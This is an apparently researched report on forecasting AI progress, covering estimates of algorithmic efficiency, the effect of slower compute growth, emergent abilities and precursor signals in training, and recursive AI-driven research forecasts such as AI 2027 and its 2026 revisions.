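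Nobody can observe A directly, so researchers infer it as whatever compute leaves unexplained. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that labour and capital don't explain and that economists attribute to better technology. The calculation requires a value for k, which the trend alone cannot supply. If A and F both grow exponentially, their logarithms are both straight lines over time, and so is the sum. The capability scale behind the ECI has risen by about 0.55 units a year. If compute grew fivefold each year, all of these explanations fit that trend equally well:

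| k | Yearly gain from compute | Yearly gain from algorithms | Implied growth in efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 0.55 | 0 | None |
| 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 3 times a year |
| 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 20 times a year |

A longer record would not help separate the effects of compute and algorithms as long as both kept growing steadily, just as steady growth makes it hard to separate the effects of time and production on solar costs. A forecaster who expects both to continue at the same pace can extend the trend without separating them, but their individual contributions matter once either one speeds up or slows down.

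### Estimates of algorithmic progress

One way to find k is to compare models released at about the same time but trained with different amounts of compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did this for about 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They measured performance by the prediction error L, which shows how badly a model predicts the next word in a standard collection of text. Leaving out a constant that their data could not pin down, the model is

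$$L = \frac{c_1}{N^{\alpha}}\,e^{-a(Y-Y_0)} + \frac{c_2}{D^{\beta}}\,e^{-b(Y-Y_0)}$$

N is the size of the model, D is the amount of training text, and Y is the publication date. The exponents α and β measure how much a larger model or more text reduces the error, while a and b measure how fast the error falls over time when N and D stay the same. Dividing a by α gives the yearly growth in effective model size, and dividing b by β gives the growth in effective data. Since compute is roughly proportional to N times D, adding the two rates gives the growth in effective compute. By this estimate, the compute needed for a given error halved about every 8 months (95% interval 5 to 14), so it fell almost threefold each year.

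The estimate covers only pre-training, the main stage in which a model learns from text, and it assumes that every developer has equally good algorithms at a given date. Whitfill (2025) objects in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that developers choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their algorithms work. If developers with better algorithms use less data, the regression underestimates the benefit of data and attributes too much progress to the passage of time. In a simulation with true progress of 45% a year, a correlation of −0.5 between data and algorithm quality raised the estimate to 93%, and a correlation of +0.5 lowered it to 16.5%.

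The bias could be large. Experiments that hold the algorithm fixed put β at about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues' regression gives about 0.04. Because the estimate of progress is divided by β, a β nine times too small makes the exponential growth rate nine times too high. If the whole estimate were wrong by this factor, efficiency would grow by only about 13% a year instead of threefold. Whitfill calls this a first-pass figure because the experiments and the regression differ in other ways. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a co-author of the 2024 study calls the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

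*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* avoids much of this problem by estimating k within families of models. Meta trained each generation of its LLaMA models in several sizes with the same method and data, so differences within a generation should come from compute. Three generations give k values of 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12, with an average of 0.168. After subtracting the effect of compute, the capability of leading models still rose 0.297 units a year. The growth in efficiency is therefore

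$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6 \text{ times a year}$$

The estimates range from 1× to 50× a year, mostly because k is so uncertain. Using LLaMA 3.1 alone gives 20× a year, and the paper offers no explanation for LLaMA 3.1's low k. The method also assumes that k is the same for other companies' models, which rarely come in families with published compute.

The highest estimates are for catch-up progress, or how quickly later developers can match an existing capability with less compute. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) estimates it for 2023 to 2025. For each of several scores on a benchmark index, Scher listed the models that reached that score with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to their compute over time. Compute fell 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold a year on a weighted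 average of the lines.

Estimates from individual scores ranged from 2 to 30,000 times a year. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) found a similar problem in image recognition, where estimates could vary about tenfold depending on whether the chosen performance level was easy or difficult. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one critic suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had caused the high result. Without them, the average fell only to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The critic withdrew that objection but still considered the figures too high, partly because developers increasingly tune models to benchmarks. Scher forecast a factor of 20 for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

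Catch-up progress is a poor guide to when the best models will reach a new milestone. Later developers can use distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one, but a developer at the frontier has no better model to imitate. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with about 3% of its training compute. Analysts usually count only the small model's compute, so part of the apparent efficiency gain comes from leaving out the large model's compute. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) raises the possibility that catch-up could also slow if leading companies keep more of their innovations secret.

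### Whether the gains depend on scale

All these estimates assume that a better algorithm saves the same share of compute in small and large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small language models. They started with a modern transformer, the type of network behind current language models, and reversed its improvements one at a time. Most of the improvements each saved less than half the compute. Together, all the improvements they studied, including the switch from an older type of network called an LSTM, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, whereas Ho and colleagues' rate implies a factor of 22,000 for 2012 to 2023.

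Most of the missing gains may appear only at larger scales. When Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a modest level of performance but 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extended to the large training runs of 2023, their results imply that switching from LSTMs to transformers reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352. Dividing compute better between model size and training data reduces it by another factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the total gain, which is a factor of 3,360, or about 2.1 a year.

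A single invention can therefore look like years of steady algorithmic progress, because its advantage grows as developers use more compute. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of modern transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency grows 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but doesn't grow when measured against a slightly simpler transformer.

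The evidence for this is suggestive but limited. The experiments used at most 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, so applying them to the largest models means extrapolating across five orders of magnitude, as Epoch AI points out. Gundlach and colleagues also ran no experiments on better training data, which Epoch AI considers a major source of the gains, and their study ends before reasoning models appeared. Older data cannot settle the question either, because when Ho and colleagues allowed the effect of scale to change over time, their model predicted almost as well as the version without this change.

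### The effect of a compute slowdown

Suppose the growth of training compute falls from 5 times a year to 2, while efficiency keeps growing at its old rate. Capability depends on the logarithm of effective compute, so the share of its former speed that remains is

$$\frac{\ln 2 + \ln g}{\ln 5 + \ln g}$$

where g is the yearly growth in efficiency. The table applies this to an ECI score of 180, which the best models would reach in August 2027 at 14 points a year. It assumes that the slowdown began in September 2026 and affected new models at once.

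| Growth in efficiency | Growth in effective compute before | After | Speed kept | Score of 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times a year | 15 times | 6 times | 66% | January 2028 |
| 6 times a year | 30 times | 12 times | 73% | December 2027 |
| 60 times a year | 300 times | 120 times | 84% | October 2027 |

Efficiency estimates that differ by a factor of twenty change this date by less than four months. But for a milestone five years away on the old trend, the delay would be about one year with the highest estimate and two and a half years with the lowest.

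Progress would slow more if algorithmic gains also depend on compute. In Gundlach and colleagues' comparison with LSTMs, efficiency rose 63% a year while compute grew about 4.1 times, so a tenfold increase in compute made the algorithmic advantage about 2.2 times larger. If the same relationship accounts for part of a measured threefold gain, progress keeps 54% of its speed instead of 66%. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme case, in which capability, measured as a level instead of a logarithm, is

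$$C = \min(A,F)\cdot F$$

If A is 100 and F is 10, capability is 100. Raising A to 1,000 changes nothing, but doubling F to 20 raises capability to 400. In this case, better algorithms don't help until developers have enough compute to use them. The paper also gives a reason to expect a milder effect. Growing compute may have led researchers to algorithms that work best at large scale, and they might look for other kinds if it stopped growing.

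Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model this with an equation that economists use for research:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

E is the compute used for experiments, and λ determines how much more progress extra experiments produce. β has a different meaning from before. When it is positive, each further percentage gain in efficiency takes more experiments than the last. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, which is proportional to E^λ/A^β. For this rate to stay constant, A^β has to grow as fast as E^λ. The growth rate of efficiency therefore settles at λ/β times that of experimental compute.

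If developers devote a fixed share of their compute to experiments, both drivers of progress grow in proportion to total compute, so halving compute's growth rate halves the speed of progress. If compute growth slows from 5 times a year to 2 times a year, progress slows to ln 2 / ln 5, or 43%, of its old speed, whatever the rate of algorithmic progress was. The ECI would then not reach 180 until October 2028.

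This model leaves out the number of researchers. When Whitfill and colleagues include staff, which has grown about 1.6 times a year at OpenAI, halving the growth of compute slows progress by 45% instead of 50%. With the same figures, progress slows by about half if compute growth falls from 5 times a year to 2 times a year. They also assume that AI systems cannot speed up research enough to overcome a shortage of compute.

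The two views' predictions would differ most if compute stopped growing entirely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that better algorithms would still add about 0.3 units of capability a year, more than half the recent pace. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, a fixed amount of experimental compute produces percentage gains that shrink towards zero.

### Time horizons with slower compute growth

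Whitfill and colleagues used their model to forecast METR's time horizons from OpenAI's spending. They estimated the company's research compute for 2018 to 2025, partly from tax filings, and combined it with OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, as reported by The Information. On these projections, compute grows at about its old rate until 2028 and more slowly after that. In their model, this slowdown delays an AI system with a 50% time horizon of one month from 2029 to 2033. At an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years.

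A slowdown in growth delays distant milestones more than near ones because more of the progress toward them happens at the slower rate. If the growth rate halves after three years, a milestone four years away on the old trend arrives one year late, and one eight years away arrives five years late.

To check the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 that differed mainly in compute. Ten times as much compute gave a time horizon about 2.8 times as long, and the relationship was close to a straight line on logarithmic scales. Combined with METR's horizons, this slope implies that efficiency grows by a factor of about 3.5 a year, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 37. The line showed signs of flattening for the largest models. Allowing for this in the forecast raises the delay for a one-week horizon from two years to seven.

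The forecast dates are out of date. At the seven-month doubling time that both forecasts start from, horizons would reach one week a little over a year before they reach one month in 2029. METR's November 2026 update already reports a horizon of about a working week. The faster growth is also hard to explain with the model, in which a lasting speed-up in horizon growth requires faster growth in compute. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the recent acceleration at Anthropic, and Epoch AI's essay observes that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. A rapid increase in experimental compute could reconcile the model with these observations, but outsiders have no good figures for it.

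### An attempt to join the records

Costa set out to forecast when AI systems would reach a set of capability milestones. The plan was to relate each system's capability to its training compute, then use the trend in compute to date the milestones. Costa built the database, which runs to 12 August 2026, but could not carry out the planned analysis without strong extra assumptions, for reasons the audit explains.

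The main obstacle was that only seven systems had both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon, although 43 had the first and 26 had the second. Estimating the missing values from other systems would be risky, because the values are not missing at random. Disclosure of compute depends on the company, the date and whether the company releases the model's weights. Compute may therefore relate to capability differently in the systems without compute figures.

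The capability measure has changed as well. Costa compared seven systems that METR had tested on both its old and new sets of tasks. On a logarithmic scale, differences between systems were about 1.2 times as large on the new set (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39), so a doubling on the old scale corresponds to a factor of 2.3 on the new one. A forecaster who combined old and new horizons without correcting for this would mistake an effect of the change in tasks for progress. Costa calculates that reliably detecting a 10% difference between the scales would take about 31 systems tested on both.

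METR produced 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the database, so a flaw in its tasks could affect most of the results in the same way. Costa proposes repeatedly testing a fixed group of open-weight models alongside the closed ones. The compute behind many open models is known, so this would provide the missing data linking compute to time horizons, at least for those models.

None of the closed frontier models from 2026 in the sample has a public compute estimate, so an analysis of the sample would not reveal what drives their progress. Epoch AI also says there is too little public data to estimate a trend in the compute used for post-training, the later stage that includes training in reasoning. Developers keep their training records private and often do not disclose how much compute a model used to produce its test answers. If progress slows in 2027, outsiders without these figures will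 not be able to tell whether the cause is a lack of new ideas or a temporary shortage of compute, from which progress might recover as soon as new data centres open.

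## When an ability appears during a model's training

The ECI can rise steadily while the score on one task stays near zero and then climbs within a single generation of models. While that score is flat, forecasters have no trend to extrapolate, so they can predict the climb only if something underlying the score is measurably improving.

### How steady progress can look like a jump

Suppose a task has ten steps and a model must get all of them right. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, the model solves the task with probability p¹⁰:

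| Accuracy per step | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 98% | 82% |

On a benchmark of 100 tasks that each require ten correct steps, a model with 60% accuracy per step has an expected score of 0.6% and will more often than not solve none. If accuracy per step rises by 5 points a year, the expected score reaches 2.8% after two years. It reaches 50% less than five years after that, when accuracy per step is 93.3%. A straight line through the first two expected scores would put 50% more than forty years away.

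Scores like these started a dispute in 2022, when Wei, Tay and colleagues published *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They listed dozens of abilities that larger models had and smaller models lacked, called them emergent, and concluded that extrapolating from smaller models could not predict them. On one set of arithmetic problems, for example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, and Google's LaMDA models until 10²³. On another test, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance. GPT-3's developers suggested that the model's design might be the cause, but PaLM, a later model of the same general design, beat chance with about eight times the compute.

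Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the choice of metric produces many of these jumps. They took GPT-3's answers to multiplication and addition problems and measured how far each one was from the correct answer, instead of marking it right or wrong. The jump became a smooth improvement. When they kept the strict marking but used many more problems, even the smallest models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, they found that two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for more than 92% of the claimed jumps.

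A forecaster should therefore look for a metric that gives partial credit. Converting that metric back into a score on whole tasks is harder than the table suggests, because errors are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. If a model gets every step right on half the tasks and 80% of steps right on the other half, it averages 90% per step but solves 55% of the tasks, instead of the 35% expected if errors were independent.

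### Jumps that a smoother metric does not remove

Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim that every jump comes from the metric. Wei and colleagues had already called the metric an incomplete explanation at best, partly because models' scores also jump on multiple-choice tests, which don't require a chain of correct steps. For those tests, Schaeffer and colleagues switched to the Brier score, which measures the error in the probabilities a model gives to the options, and LaMDA's jumps disappeared.

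Continuous metrics do not remove the jump on every benchmark. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) applied the same continuous metric to MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and to C-Eval, another multiple-choice benchmark. Scores still began to improve only after the model's prediction error in pre-training fell below a certain level. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) also found jumps on MMLU and on a test of common sense when it measured the probability of the correct answer.

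The statistic that Schaeffer and colleagues used to find jumps can miss them. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The statistic is 8.5, below the cut-off for a jump.

Even when a smoother metric removes the jump, we may still not know when the ability will appear. Wei and colleagues found that prediction error on six BIG-Bench tasks improved at model sizes where the ordinary, stricter score was still flat, but they could not predict from this the size at which that score would rise. For many purposes the stricter score is the one that matters, since a program with a fatal error in one of its ten steps still doesn't run.

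### Chance differences between training runs

Some jumps depend on the random weights a training run starts from. A number called the seed sets these weights, and two runs that differ only in their seed can end with different abilities. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the results formed two clusters, one of runs that had learned to handle longer numbers and one of runs that had not. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually.

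Suppose 30% of training runs produce an ability at one model size and 70% do at the next. A developer who trains one model of each size has a 49% chance of seeing the ability appear between them, a 42% chance of seeing no change and a 9% chance of seeing it disappear. Training many models of each size with different random seeds would show the gradual increase, but developers rarely train a large model more than once.

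Zhao and colleagues found the same split in a real language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They replaced part of its final layers with random weights and trained it further on news text mixed with MMLU questions, 80 times for each mixture. With 10% MMLU questions, some runs scored near 0% because they had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, while others reached at least the 25% expected from guessing. The two clusters remained under a continuous metric. A model three times as large reached 25% or better in all 80 runs. These results show that chance can matter near a threshold, but they come from partial retraining on deliberately limited data and don't establish how much chance matters in a full-scale training run.

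The timing also varies between training runs. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined public Pythia language models of five sizes, with ten random seeds per size, in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. Models of the same size learned to continue a repeated sequence at very different points in training, and some small ones never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, and all ten runs at each of the two largest sizes succeeded.

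Baherwani and colleagues also found that the models had mostly been missing the right attention patterns, which determine which earlier words a model uses at each point. A transformer produces these patterns with many components called attention heads. The researchers took the first saved version of a model that had an ability and copied the attention patterns of 16 heads into the previous saved version. This recovered most of the missing performance, so the earlier version already had nearly everything else it needed.

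### Hidden progress in small networks

Researchers first studied such hidden preparation in networks small enough to analyse completely. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Barak, Edelman and colleagues trained networks on parity problems. In one version, the network sees 50 random bits and must determine whether an odd number of three particular bits are 1, without being told which three. There are 19,600 possible triples, and a guess that includes only two of the correct bits does no better than chance. The error therefore stays flat for a long time, then falls suddenly.

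Barak and colleagues showed mathematically that each training step slightly strengthens the correct solution. In a simplified network, almost all of the training time passes while the error is still at least 49%. A blind search that eventually got lucky would look similar, but it would sometimes succeed almost at once, and none of a million training runs did. Networks that started from the same weights but saw different examples also learned at similar times, so the starting weights largely determined when a network learned.

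In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues measured hidden progress directly. They trained a small transformer to add numbers and take the remainder after division by 113, so that 55 + 71 gives 13. The network soon answered every training example correctly but did badly on new ones. Much later, its accuracy on new examples rose sharply, a delayed jump known as grokking.

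By taking the finished network apart, the researchers found that it represented numbers as waves of a few key frequencies and combined them with trigonometric identities. They then defined two internal measures:

- **Restricted loss** is the prediction error when the researchers remove every frequency except the key ones. It shows how well the general method works by itself.
- **Excluded loss** is the prediction error when they remove only the key frequencies. It shows how well the network does without the general method, and so how far it still relies on memorised answers.

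Both measures changed steadily before the jump. The network first memorised the examples, then built the general method, and finally removed the memorised answers. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), the jump came during this last stage, because the memorised answers had been interfering with the general method, which was already largely in place.

These measures explained the jump but could not have forecast it, because Nanda and colleagues had to examine the finished network before they knew which frequencies to track. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, reports that researchers usually derive a progress measure at the end of training and then apply it to earlier stages.

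### Predicting a jump from weaker models

A forecast can use only what is available before the jump. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are and do not yet know whether new methods will make them easier to forecast.

Snell and colleagues approached the problem by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of one task. Fine-tuned models start to improve on the task at a lower level of general ability than models that see only a few examples in their prompt, and more fine-tuning data lowers that level further. The researchers described this with

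$$\text{score} = A\max\big(E(D)-L,\,0\big)+B, \qquad E(D)=k(\log D)^{\alpha}+C$$

L is the model's pre-training error, which falls as models get better, and D is the number of fine-tuning examples. The score stays at B until L falls below E, and then rises. Snell and colleagues estimated E for several values of D and extrapolated down to the handful of examples in a prompt to predict the point at which an ordinary model starts to succeed.

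They tested the method on four benchmarks where the jump had already happened, using only models from before the jump. The predictions were close on all four, and in some cases the method worked with models trained with a quarter of the compute needed for the jump. If training compute grows fivefold a year, that gives about ten months' notice.

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, extended the range by giving weak models help with the test itself. In their most successful version, a stronger model that has the worked solution influences the weaker model's choice of each word. Between a floor and a ceiling, accuracy follows an S-shaped curve in

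$$\beta_1 C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3$$

where C is the logarithm (base 10) of training compute and H is the amount of help. If β₁ were 1.5 and β₂ were 3, half a unit of help would be worth as much as ten times the compute. Weak models with help therefore reveal the shape of the curve, and setting H to zero gives a forecast for a stronger model without help.

Van Adrichem and colleagues used models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations to predict how a model trained with 10²³ would score on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. Their forecast was within 3 points of the true score, 25.9%. On its own, an ordinary curve fitted to the same models gave a forecast 13 points too low. Averaging over several seeds was important here as well. The mean error across different sets of training models was 10.2 points with one seed for most model sizes, and 3.3 with all the seeds.

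At fivefold growth a year, a thousandfold increase in compute would take more than four years, which would be a long lead time. But the large model already existed, and only one of the study's five model families was built to differ only in scale. Forecasts based on simpler hints, which show the model part of the solution, were substantially too high or too low beyond a tenfold increase in compute. The method also needs problems with known solutions, so it can't be used for work that nobody has done yet.

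### A forecast from inside the training run

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried to predict the training step at which an individual model would gain induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. After "Lake Geneva … Lake", for example, the model should predict "Geneva". Transformers do this with two attention heads in successive layers. The first, called a previous-token head, records which word came before each word. The second finds the word that followed "Lake" last time and copies it.

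The first head has to form before the pair can work, so Howe used it as the warning signal, or precursor. In the main experiment, Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers, which differed only in their seed, on an artificial language with repeated passages. An alarm went off when a head's previous-token score reached 0.10. Howe counted the ability as present when repetition improved the model's predictions by 2 nats at two checks in a row. An improvement of 2 nats means the model puts about 7.4 times as much probability on the correct word.

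The models gained the ability between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm came a median of 975 steps earlier, a lead of about 15% of the training steps up to that point. The models gained the ability in almost exactly the order in which their alarms went off (a rank correlation of 0.977). A rule based on the model's overall prediction error matched the order equally well, but gave only 50 steps' notice.

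Howe used 15 of the runs for calibration, to turn the alarm into an interval. The method, split-conformal prediction, measures how far the forecasts missed in those runs and makes the interval wide enough to cover misses of that size. The intervals were about 300 steps wide and contained the event in all 15 remaining runs. This precision is useful, but the models were so similar that a forecaster who ignored the alarm and always guessed step 6,525, the middle of the range, would never have been wrong by more than 875 steps.

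Howe then fixed the rule, recorded it publicly and tested it blind on new configurations, scoring each one once. Halving the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights, was later found to more than double the number of steps between the alarm and the event. Across 80 runs, however, the alarm came at a fairly constant 84% of the time to the event, so Howe tested a proportional rule in a third blind trial.

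| Test | What was new | Forecast interval after the alarm | Events inside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out runs | Seeds only | About 300 steps wide | 15 of 15 |
| First blind test | Wider network, less repetition | 825 to 1,125 steps later | 10 of 10 |
| Second blind test | A different artificial language | 825 to 1,125 steps later | 9 of 10 |
| Third blind test | A different learning rate | 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step | 5 of 5 |

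The proportional rule applies to more situations but is much less precise. After an alarm at step 5,500, it predicts that the event will occur between steps 6,105 and 7,480, a range nearly as wide as the spread of dates in the original 30 runs.

### False alarms

A warning signal is of little use if it also appears in models that never gain the ability. The main experiment and the first blind test therefore included 18 runs that could not learn induction, because Howe had either removed all repetition from their training text or given the models only one layer. None of these runs set off an alarm. With so few runs, this only rules out false-alarm rates above roughly 15%, at 95% confidence.

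The choice of blocked runs matters more than their number. In the original language, a previous-token head helps a model only when text repeats, so the precursor did not form in the blocked runs. Howe then designed a language in which such a head also helps with ordinary prediction, and the alarm went off in all ten blocked runs.

A combined rule, which also requires a slight improvement in copying at the same check, gave no false alarms in those ten runs. It also ranked the ten successful runs in the right order, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. With only ten runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 26%, and the combined rule, too, might fail on another language. In earlier arithmetic experiments, Howe found no rule that kept false alarms to 5%, because the blocked runs showed more signs of progress than the successful ones did before their jumps.

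### Whether the method would work on larger models

The order of events also seems to hold outside Howe's artificial languages. In seven public series of language models from three families, with up to about a billion parameters, the previous-token head formed before the ability to copy. But the developers saved too few intermediate versions to test the timing. In one series, the head was present after 1 billion words or word pieces of training text, and the next available version with the ability was saved at 21 billion. Public series also usually contain only one run per configuration, so they cannot show whether the signal distinguishes runs where the ability appears early from runs where it appears late.

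Induction is an unusually favourable case because researchers already knew its precursor. Critical slowing down is meant to warn of many kinds of tipping point without such knowledge, but Howe's attempt at a similarly general signal failed its confirmation test. Nobody has identified a precursor for abilities such as planning a research project, which probably depend on many mechanisms. Howe also did the study alone and recorded the advance plans in a personal public repository instead of an independent registry, so a replication by another group would add a lot.

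Even if the method worked on the largest models, it would give short notice. If an ability appeared 60 days into a training run, an alarm at 84% of that time would come more than nine days earlier. That could give a developer time to pause the run or prepare safety tests, but it would not help outsiders, who can't see inside the model during training, or anyone trying to date a milestone years ahead. The methods of Snell and van Adrichem are better for long-range forecasts because they apply to models whose training hasn't started.

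Calibration would also be expensive. Howe trained 118 small language models on a single consumer graphics card, whereas a leading developer trains its largest model once. Howe suggests that developers create smaller blocked runs by removing the data an ability depends on, such as repeated text for copying. For an ability as broad as software engineering, it is hard to identify data that could be removed without making the model worse at almost everything else.

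## When AI speeds up AI research

AI developers now use their own systems to write code, run experiments and analyse results for the next generation, so AI progress depends partly on how capable AI already is. Solar power has a mild version of this feedback, because cheaper modules sell better and higher production may make them cheaper still. The feedback could be much stronger in AI, and outsiders see little of it because it happens inside companies that release only some of their models and figures.

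### Two milestones

The AI Futures Project, a research group, forecasts when an automated coder will arrive, meaning an AI system so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. No company is likely to face that choice, so forecasters will have to infer when AI has reached this threshold from how much it speeds up coding.

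Anthropic's safety policy uses another milestone as a threshold, which is that AI doubles the pace of AI progress for a sustained period. This milestone concerns the speed of progress rather than AI's abilities. To put a date on it, a forecaster needs an estimate of the present pace, a rule for how long the doubled pace must last, and an estimate of how fast progress would be without AI's help, which nobody can observe, even inside Anthropic.

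### How feedback changes the date

Suppose a time horizon has to double ten times to reach a threshold, and the first doubling takes four months. If every doubling takes as long, the horizon gets there in 40 months. If AI speeds up research and each doubling is 10% shorter than the one before, the total is

$$4\times\frac{1-0.9^{10}}{1-0.9}\approx 26 \text{ months}$$

If each doubling is instead 10% longer, perhaps because good ideas become harder to find, the total is 64 months.

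| Each doubling is | Growth after 12 months | Growth after 24 months | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% shorter than the last | 10 times | About 400 times | 26 months |
| The same | 8 times | 64 times | 40 months |
| 10% longer than the last | 7 times | About 30 times | 64 months |

After a year, the fast curve is about 30% above the steady one. That is well within METR's margin of error for a single system, so a forecaster could not tell the three curves apart. After two years, the fast curve is obviously different, at more than six times the height of the steady one, but only two of the 26 months remain.

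The fast curve cannot continue for ever. Its doublings take less than 40 months in total, however many there are, so the horizon would become infinite at 40 months, when a steady curve would have doubled ten times. Something, such as a shortage of compute, has to slow the growth before then, but the early part of the curve doesn't show when that will happen.

The research equation that Whitfill and colleagues used for compute slowdowns shows what decides between the three cases. Suppose AI systems do the research, and twice the algorithmic efficiency A lets the same computers run twice as many of them. Research effort then grows in proportion to A, and the equation becomes

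$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt}\propto A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

Here λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress, and β measures how much harder each further gain is to find. If λ is larger than β, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last. It takes 10% less if λ is larger by only 0.15, and 10% more if β is larger by about 0.14. Small differences between two exponents that researchers can measure only roughly can therefore change the forecast from 26 months to 64.

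Experiments also need compute, which better algorithms do not supply, and this weakens the loop. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case in which better algorithms eventually add nothing until compute grows, and the loop stops.

### How AI 2027 arrived at its date

The best-known forecast with such a loop is *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. For the forecast behind it, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, dated a slightly more demanding milestone, the superhuman coder. With 5% of its compute, a company could run 30 times as many of these coders as it has research engineers, each working 30 times as fast as its best engineer. They built the date as follows:

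1. Take the best 80% time horizon among public systems, which was 15 minutes in March 2025.
2. Choose the horizon that a superhuman coder would need.
3. Count the doublings in between. The first takes 4.5 months, and later ones take the same time, 10% less or 10% more.
4. Add about 4 months to make the system fast and cheap enough.
5. Shorten the remaining time as AI speeds up research.
6. Subtract about 1.2 months, because companies have better models internally than the ones they have released.

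Lifland and Jurkovic disagreed most about the required horizon. Jurkovic chose 1.5 months, while Lifland chose 10 years, with an 80% interval from 1 month to 1,200 years. The ten years apply to tasks like METR's. For real work, timed with the best engineers, their forecast gives six months. With 2,000 working hours in a year, the third step alone takes this long:

| Required horizon | Doublings | Each 10% shorter | All the same | Each 10% longer |
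|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 10 | 29 months | 45 months | 71 months |
| 10 years | 16.3 | 37 months | 73 months | 168 months |

An 80-fold disagreement about the threshold moves the forecast date by only eight months if doubling times shrink, but by eight years if they grow. Lifland gave shrinking doubling times a probability of 45% and Jurkovic gave them 40%. Both gave growing doubling times 10%.

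These shrinking doublings do not come from AI's help with research, which enters only in the fifth step. Lifland and Jurkovic argued that a system that can do a one-month task may need little more to do a two-month task, whereas going from one hour to two takes new skills. Faster growth in time horizons would therefore not prove that the feedback loop had started.

For the fifth step, they estimated how much AI speeds up progress now and how much it will when the superhuman coder arrives, then interpolated. If the factor is 1.1 now and 8.5 at the end, it should be 1.87 halfway, because the excess over 1 grows exponentially from 0.1 to 7.5. Their code did not subtract the 1 before interpolating, so it gave 3.06. They later estimated that this error changed the median date by about nine months.

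They also tried a second method, which starts when AI systems max out RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research tasks, and adds the time needed to close each remaining gap between those tasks and real work. Lifland's median estimates for the gaps add up to about 43 months at the 2024 pace of progress, and those of two professional forecasters add up to about 75. The biggest disagreement was over how long AI would need to learn to work without ready-made tests, which Lifland put at 6 months and the professionals at 18.

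Both methods initially gave Lifland and Jurkovic medians of 2027 or 2028. A month later, Lifland's revised versions gave 2029 and 2030. When the forecasters also considered factors outside the models, Jurkovic's median was 2028, Lifland's was 2030, and that of three professional forecasters was 2033.

### The revisions of 2026

The AI Futures Project replaced this model in December 2025 and has since revised its dates twice. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. According to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He had also lowered the required 80% horizon from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him.

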